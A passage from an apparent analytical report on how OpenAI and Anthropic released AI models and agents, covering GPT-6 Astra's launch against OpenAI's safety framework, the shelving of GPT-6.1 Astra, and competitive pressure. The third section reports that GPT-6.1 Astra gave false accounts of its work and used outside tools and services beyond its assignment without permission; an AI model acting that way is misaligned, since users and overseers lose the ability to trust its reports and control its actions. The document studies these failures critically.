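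OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

It isn't clear that this followed OpenAI's own rules. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. By 18 August, OpenAI had defined stronger requirements and begun to apply them. Some Astra training had continued under the new controls, while other work was still paused. Whether that satisfies the framework depends on how complete the safeguards had to be. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*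 reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

Later that month OpenAI held back an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not do so, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

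Tool use was a large part of why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes two problems that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, discussed with the Wall Street Journal: the model didn't follow instructions closely enough, and it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It also used outside tools and services that its assignment didn't cover, without asking permission. Each of these problems is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot. For example, a confirmation step does little good if the agent gives the user a false account of its work.

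This is good evidence that a release test can stop a product. But OpenAI held back a model rather than an interface, and the apps that GPT-6.1 Astra would have used remained available with other models. The decision was also easier because OpenAI had other models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more the week before. Companies rarely have to announce that they have shelved an interface, so there may be similar decisions that outsiders never hear about.

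### Competition, technical difficulty and customer demand

Competition is the most obvious explanation for early releases, and OpenAI's framework accounts for it. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The clause applies only to severe harms. It shows that OpenAI expected pressure from competitors, but not that this pressure caused any particular launch.

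The timing of launches is also ambiguous. Anthropic advertised Claude as the first frontier model with computer use in public beta, so it clearly saw some value in being first. OpenAI released Operator 93 days later, which is consistent with a race. But OpenAI had reportedly delayed Operator over prompt injection, and Operator launched with a monitor and confirmations, which Anthropic's beta had largely left to developers. Competition may have made OpenAI hurry or given it a reason to offer something safer.

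There is direct evidence of customer demand, though the companies chose which customers to name. Six businesses tried computer use before its public release, and some of them were building products with it. TechTarget quoted the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe, who called agents "the next big thing" and said everyone was trying to work out how to use them safely. So customers wanted safeguards too. However, an employee who asks for an agent can try a beta right away, but often someone else has to investigate the agent's mistakes, and that person may not discover that a log is missing until something goes wrong.

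Defences against prompt injection are still weak because the problem is technically difficult, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has found a complete defence after years of trying. Technical difficulty doesn't explain Atlas's missing compliance logs or its default for Business customers. Logging a browser agent takes work, but OpenAI had been exporting ChatGPT conversations for more than a year when Atlas launched, and it could have changed the default with a single setting.

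The most likely explanation for those simpler gaps is that the companies prioritized features over controls that only some customers asked for. This is an inference from what they released and when. Internal launch records could show whether engineers proposed finishing the logs first, how long that would have taken, and whether a manager cited a competitor when deciding not to wait.
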